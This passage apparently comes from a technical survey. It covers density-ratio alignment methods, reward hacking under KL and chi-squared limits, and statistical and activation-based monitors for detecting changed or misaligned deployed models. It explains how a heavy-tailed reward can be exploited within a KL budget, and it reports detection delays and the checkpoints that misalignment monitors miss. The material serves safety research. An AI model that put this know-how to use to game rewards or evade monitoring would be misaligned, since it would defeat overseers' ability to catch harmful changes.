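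The assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. It requires the same $t$ for every prompt, although a model usually answers easy questions well far more often than hard ones. It also requires the labeled responses to come from the reference model. Higuchi and Suzuki trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on public datasets of labeled responses. The method matched or beat two other methods for unpaired labels on four of five benchmarks. It also did about as well as direct preference optimization, which has the additional information of which response people preferred in each pair. These results don't show that the learned ratios were accurate.

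Training was unstable at first. If the model makes a bad response nearly $1/t$ times as likely as the reference did, the estimated ratio of bad to good approaches zero and the loss grows without limit. Higuchi and Suzuki stopped the resulting gradient spikes by passing each loss through a function that flattens large values. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues point out in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) that using this function removes the guarantee of convergence.

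The alternative method fits the ratio of $p^+$ to the mixture, which is the relative density ratio from the section on estimators. Under the mixture assumption, this ratio equals $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the language model can represent it directly as $\pi_{\text{ft}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training raises a good response's probability until $\pi_{\text{ft}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ plays the role of $t$, and lowers it if the ratio goes higher. The weight on each response's gradient therefore stays bounded, and the convergence guarantee holds without the flattening function.

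With $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit on a whole response's log-ratio is 2.3 nats, or a tenfold increase in probability. The loss applies this limit only to responses in the training data, so other responses could still become far more than ten times as likely.

### Whether a divergence limit prevents reward hacking

In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a KL penalty prevented reward hacking. But a KL limit can fail if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Suppose ordinary responses score between 0 and 10, but one nonsense string, which the reference model writes once in a billion responses, scores 10,000. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds 10 points to the average score and increases the KL divergence by only 0.013 nats. Writing it every time raises the divergence to 20.7 nats, which is small compared with a score of 10,000.

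The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of a response's rarity under the original model, so reward hacking outweighs the penalty whenever errors in the reward grow faster than that logarithm. Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved more generally in 2024 that if the reward has a heavy tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward within any KL limit, however small.

Bounding the reward closes this loophole because Pinsker's inequality then limits how far the average score can move. But if the KL limit is 2 nats or more, the inequality can't rule out complete failure.

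A chi-squared limit restricts increases in rare responses much more tightly. In the nonsense example, raising the frequency to one in a thousand gives a chi-squared of about 1,000. A limit of 1 would keep the frequency to about 3 in 100,000, which adds only 0.3 points to the average. But that limit also caps the reverse KL for a whole response at 0.69 nats, which leaves little room for useful changes to long responses.

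Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee based on chi-squared. If the proxy and true rewards have correlation $c$ on the base policy's behavior, then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{c}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. The film-review model's KL of 6.76 nats implies a chi-squared of at least 860, and its proxy gain would have to exceed 17 standard deviations before the guarantee ruled out any harm. Policies can do much better than this worst case, as the simulators show, but a developer can't count on it.

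The guarantee also requires the true chi-squared, which a discriminator may estimate badly. Once the nonsense string makes up one in a thousand responses, a sample of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of containing it. If it appears, a developer who knows its probability under both models can compute its ratio of a million exactly. A discriminator would almost certainly have no reference examples of the string, so its estimate of the ratio would be nearly arbitrary.

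## Audits of deployed models for changed outputs

Detecting whether a deployed model has changed takes far less data than measuring how much it has changed. An auditor can combine weak evidence from many responses and stop collecting them once the evidence is strong enough. Large changes are the easiest to detect, even though they make density ratios hard to estimate.

### The sequential likelihood ratio test

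If an auditor suspects that a provider has replaced the reference model with a particular fine-tuned model, and can compute both models' probabilities, the auditor can use the sequential likelihood ratio test, which has three steps.

1. Send a prompt to the deployed model and compute the density ratio of its response.
2. Multiply this ratio by the ratios of all earlier responses.
3. Raise an alarm if the product has reached $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate. Otherwise, send another prompt.

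If the reference model is still running, the product averages 1 after any number of responses. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to $\alpha$, so the auditor can check after every response. If the fine-tuned model is running, the logarithm of the product grows by the reverse KL per response on average, and it has to reach $\ln(1/\alpha)$. The expected number of responses is therefore about

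$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ft}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, detecting a drift of 0.1 nats per response takes about 46 responses on average (4.6/0.1, where 4.6 is ln(1/0.01)). Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, cite a classical result that no test with the same false-alarm guarantee can detect every such change in fewer responses on average.

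Those 46 responses are too few to measure the drift well. If the log-ratios are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 0.45 nats, so the average over 46 responses has a standard error of 0.07 nats. Reducing that to 0.01 nats would take 2,000 responses. The average log-ratio when the alarm sounds is also too high, because the test stops when the sum happens to be large. In this example, it would average about 0.14 nats instead of 0.1.

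The formula assumes that the change happened before the test began. The product shrinks while the reference model is running. If the forward KL is also 0.1 nats, the log of the product is about −100 after 1,000 unchanged responses, and a change at that point would take about 1,000 more responses to detect. Restarting the test regularly avoids this delay, but each restart adds a chance of a false alarm.

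### When the auditor has to guess the new model

Auditors rarely know which model to suspect. They can run the same test with a guess, $m$, in place of the fine-tuned model. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because the ratio of any model's probabilities to the reference model's averages 1 over reference responses. But the log of the product now grows more slowly, by

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ft}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ft}}\,\|\,m)$$

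per response. If the drift is 0.1 nats and the guess is 0.05 nats from the deployed model, the test needs about 92 responses instead of 46. If the guess is further from the deployed model than the reference is, the alarm may never come.

The auditor can run the test for $K$ guesses at once and average the products. The average is at least $1/K$ times the best guess's product, so averaging reduces the evidence by at most $\ln K$ nats compared with using the best guess alone. With 100 guesses, one of them exactly right, the test would need at most about 46 extra responses.

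Harris and colleagues base the guess on what a provider would gain from changing the model. In their theoretical game, a provider earns a reward for each response until a monitor raises an alarm. The provider's total gain is then about

$$\ln(1/\alpha)\times\frac{\text{average reward per response}}{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ft}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

so the provider does best by maximizing reward per nat. Harris and colleagues show that the solution is the familiar KL-penalized training objective, with the penalty strength $\beta$ equal to the highest reward per nat that any model can achieve. On this reading, the KL penalty is the cost of being distinguishable from the reference model.

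For example, suppose the reference model writes response C 10 percent of the time, each C earns the provider 1, and every response costs 0.2. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent needs two responses to catch a model that always writes C, and by then the provider has gained 1.6. A model that writes C a third of the time gains only 0.13 per response, but the monitor needs about 15 responses to catch it, so the total gain is about 2.0.

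Harris and colleagues tested the monitor in a setting where the provider charges by the token and so profits from longer responses. The provider and the monitor separately trained a model to write longer continuations of "Once upon a time". The monitor knew the reference model and the provider's incentive but not the deployed model, so it used its own long-winded model as a guess at the deployed one. The table shows the average number of responses before an alarm, with the false-alarm rate in parentheses. The target false-alarm rate was 5 percent, and each figure comes from 100 trials. The margin is how far below zero the researchers set the reference model's average reward.

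| Model and margin | Deployed model known | Monitor's own guess | Mixture of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 0.1 | 1.00 (0%) | 1.08 (0%) | 1.02 (9%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.01 | 2.49 (4%) | 6.61 (6%) | 20.36 (20%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.1 | 1.89 (3%) | 5.31 (1%) | 9.47 (15%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.2 | 1.75 (4%) | 4.40 (3%) | 6.23 (9%) |

For Llama, the monitor needed 2.5 to 2.8 times as many responses when the deployed model was unknown. The mixture was slower and raised too many false alarms. An exact average of likelihood ratios would keep the false alarm rate at or below 5 percent, so the observed 20 percent suggests that the responses did not quite follow the probabilities used to score them, or that the test differed from this simple version. The experiment used only one prompt and large changes, so it provides little evidence of how well the monitor would detect subtle drift.

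### Learning the test from a behavior score

An auditor who can see only the models' text can't compute the density ratio. Richter and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring one behavior and learning, as the test runs, to tell the two models' scores apart. They describe the test as a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model has changed.

1. Send the same prompt to the reference model and the deployed model.
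2. Give each response a behavior score between 0 and 1. For toxicity, they use Perspective API, a tool that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic.
3. Feed both scores, $b$ and $b'$, to a small neural network $\phi$ trained only on earlier prompts. Its outputs stay between −0.5 and 0.5.
4. Multiply the wealth by $\dfrac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance for small changes.
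5. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and repeat.

When no change is tolerated, $\varepsilon$ is 0. If the behavior has not changed, the network's outputs for the reference and new responses are equal on average, so no betting strategy can make the expected wealth grow, and Ville's inequality again limits false alarms. If the network outputs 0.1 for the reference response and −0.2 for the new one, the wealth rises by 30 percent.

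The tolerance is a limit on the largest average difference that any network of the chosen type could find between the two sets of scores. Dividing by $e^{\varepsilon}$ cancels any growth in wealth that a permitted change could produce. A change slightly above the limit may also go undetected, because the logarithm of the wealth grows by less than that average difference.

The number of prompts needed depended strongly on the kind of change and the tolerance. The first two rows of the table use toxicity scores, and the last two use a measure of translation quality.

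| Change | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on unsafe answers | 0 | Almost 80% detection within 2,000 prompts for the mildest versions; fewer prompts for stronger ones |
| Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on five groups of unrelated tasks | 0.0038 | Every change detected in all 24 runs of 4,000 prompts |
| Llama 3 8B replaced with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model | 0.0072 | Detected in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts |
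| Llama 3 70B replaced with Aya-23-35B | 0.0604 | Never detected in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts |

Richter and colleagues set the tolerances by measuring changes they considered acceptable. The 0.0038 tolerance is the effect of different sampling settings, and the two translation tolerances are the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. For the 70B model, those examples raised the average translation score from 0.079 to 0.121, almost as high as Aya's 0.123. The tolerance was therefore nearly as large as the difference between the two models, so the lack of an alarm doesn't mean they translated equally well.

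When nothing had changed, the betting test raised one false alarm in 24 runs for Llama and none for two other models. A conventional test, repeated after every batch of new data, raised two false alarms for Llama and two for one of the other models. These counts are too small to show which method raises fewer false alarms, but only the betting test has a guarantee that covers repeated checks.

Measurement was much harder in the same setting. The estimated distance between Llama 3 and its later fine-tuned versions was still rising as the network received more training data when the researchers ran out of prompts.

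The test also can't detect changes that the behavior score misses. Richter and colleagues note that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors. Adding random noise to the scores delayed detection but did not prevent it.

### Cheaper tests for APIs

Users of an API often want to know about any change. Gao and colleagues' 2024 test uses whole responses collected before and after a possible change, and checks whether responses from the same period resemble each other more than responses from different periods. It works without log-probabilities but needs many responses, which makes frequent checks expensive.

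A simpler approach is to compare features of the text. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses word-count dictionaries, a sentiment score and measures of vocabulary diversity, and compares the distribution of each feature in two collections of text with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This distinguished OpenAI completion models of different sizes and generations, using 1,200 to 2,000 generated texts of each type per model. Such models are easier to tell apart than a model and a lightly fine-tuned copy of it.

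Testing many features produces false alarms unless the auditor corrects for the number of tests. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, an unchanged model has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one. Dima and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so 20 features would each be tested at the 0.25 percent level. They also use Fisher's method, which combines the results into one test but assumes they are independent. Two measures of vocabulary diversity on the same text clearly are not independent, so Fisher's method could raise too many alarms.

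Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use fewer tokens by choosing prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied as the most probable. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick its most probable token, but when two are tied, rounding and other small variations in the computation can change which one it picks. Even a tiny change in the parameters can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same token. The same change would usually have no visible effect on a prompt for which one token is clearly the most probable.

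In the B3IT method, the auditor first sends short random prompts three times each, keeps those that produce more than one answer, and samples each of these 50 times as a reference. In later checks, the auditor samples five of these prompts three times each and averages the total variation distance between the new samples and the reference samples. If a prompt has two equally likely output tokens, its three samples will all agree a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts only about 0.1 percent of the time.

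Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, changed by fine-tuning, deleting parameters or adding noise to them. They report the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. B3IT reached 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. A version of Gao and colleagues' test at zero temperature reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT reached 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

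On live APIs, the team found suitable prompts for up to 78 percent of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Two others may have matched a similar notice. The rest have no confirmed cause, so the trial doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

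Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the score stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. Frequent checks require a rule like this, because an hourly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged model.

### Alarms with harmless causes

A test that correctly detects a change in a model's outputs can still mislead an auditor about whether the model was replaced. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran five models with features a reseller might ordinarily add, namely various role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents, without replacing the models. Gao and colleagues' test raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials, compared with one of 16 endpoints that had no such additions. The alarms were correct that the output distributions differed, but an auditor who took them as evidence of a substituted model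 would have wrongly accused the reseller in nearly every trial.

In their own method, Fang and colleagues ask models about obscure numerical facts. They keep the questions that the reference model answers consistently under different settings, including those it always gets wrong, and measure how often the reference later disagrees with its earlier answers. An endpoint fails if it disagrees with those earlier answers significantly more often than the reference does. The method raised no false alarms in the same 30 trials and detected all 60 substitutions. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the work of preparing the questions.

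This robustness probably reduces sensitivity to fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests could keep nearly all of its factual knowledge and pass. B3IT has the opposite problem, because hardware or software updates can also break ties. The prompts it finds overlap only moderately between providers of the same model, which suggests the serving system partly determines where ties occur.

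Quantization is harder to classify. It can shift a model's probabilities about as much as fine-tuning does, as the earlier comparison of model distances showed. Whether an alarm triggered by quantization is false depends on what the provider promised. The numerical differences between engines described earlier can also add apparent drift to any test that uses exact probabilities.

Kaplan found that the unmodified Qwen model's behavior scores differed by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. With 30 independent questions, the smallest change that Kaplan's tests of self-interest and acceptance of oversight could reliably detect was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and setting. A difference between servers could therefore explain an apparent change near the lower end of that range.

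An auditor can estimate the false alarm rate by comparing copies of the unchanged model across the servers, settings and software versions in normal use. Repeated samples from one server capture only the randomness of sampling. Raising the alarm threshold to cover normal variation will also hide real changes of the same size.

### What an alarm does not reveal

How quickly a test detects a change doesn't show how harmful the change is. If a fine-tuned model opens every response with a word that the reference model used 1 percent of the time, the ratio is 100, and a likelihood ratio test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate can raise the alarm after one response. But if compliance with a dangerous request rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, even an auditor who knew exactly what to look for would wait about 100 responses on average, because almost all the evidence comes from the first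 harmful one.

In Kaplan's study, the unmodified Qwen model almost never ran out of tokens before answering. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, it ran out at least once on 30 percent of the questions, and after fine-tuning on harmful advice, on 40 percent. An auditor would easily notice that either model had changed, but the difference between them was too small to show which one had been trained on harmful advice.

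To find out what changed after an alarm, the auditor has to test specific behaviors, which can take much more data than the alarm did. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. The auditor can use an alarm to decide when that much testing is worthwhile, but still needs routine tests for rare harms, which may not trigger a general alarm.

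### Monitors that read activations

Developers can also look for drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly outside that task. The monitor works in four steps.

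1. For each of seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking, give the original model instructions to show the trait or its opposite. The difference between the average activations defines a direction for the trait.
2. Run the model on 115 neutral prompts during fine-tuning and measure how far its average activations have moved along each direction.
3. Train a statistical model on earlier fine-tuning runs to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven movements.
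4. Raise an alarm if the predicted rate exceeds 6 percent.

On held-out training datasets, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones. Monitoring only the overall size of the activation shift missed 24 percent of the dangerous checkpoints. The monitor gave advance warning in only 4 of 24 dangerous runs. In 16 others, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where bad behavior crossed the threshold.

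Nghiem and colleagues then tested whether the monitor was responding to harmful content or to fine-tuning itself. They trained each model on safe or dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For Llama, safe training moved the activations 72 percent as far as dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment rate was 21 percent as high. Across all four models, the monitor raised false alarms on 0.9 percent of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2 percent of the dangerous ones.

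Kaplan's results are less favorable, partly because they use individual trait readings without the trained predictor. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct advice shifted its power-seeking reading, and harmful advice added a further shift only about half as large. But the reading also rose steadily with the share of harmful advice, reaching 71 percent of its full shift when 75 percent of the advice was harmful. As described earlier, this change did not show in the model's answers when reasoning was on, but an auditor with access only to text could have found it by switching reasoning off.

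Activation monitors can be more informative about harm than a general output test, but their error rates were measured on past training runs and may not hold for new ones. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated monitors on small, partial parameter updates, then applied them to models whose parameters had all been trained, where they missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints. The monitor version that had worked best missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model until the researchers recalibrated it on that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not make it comparably reliable on them.
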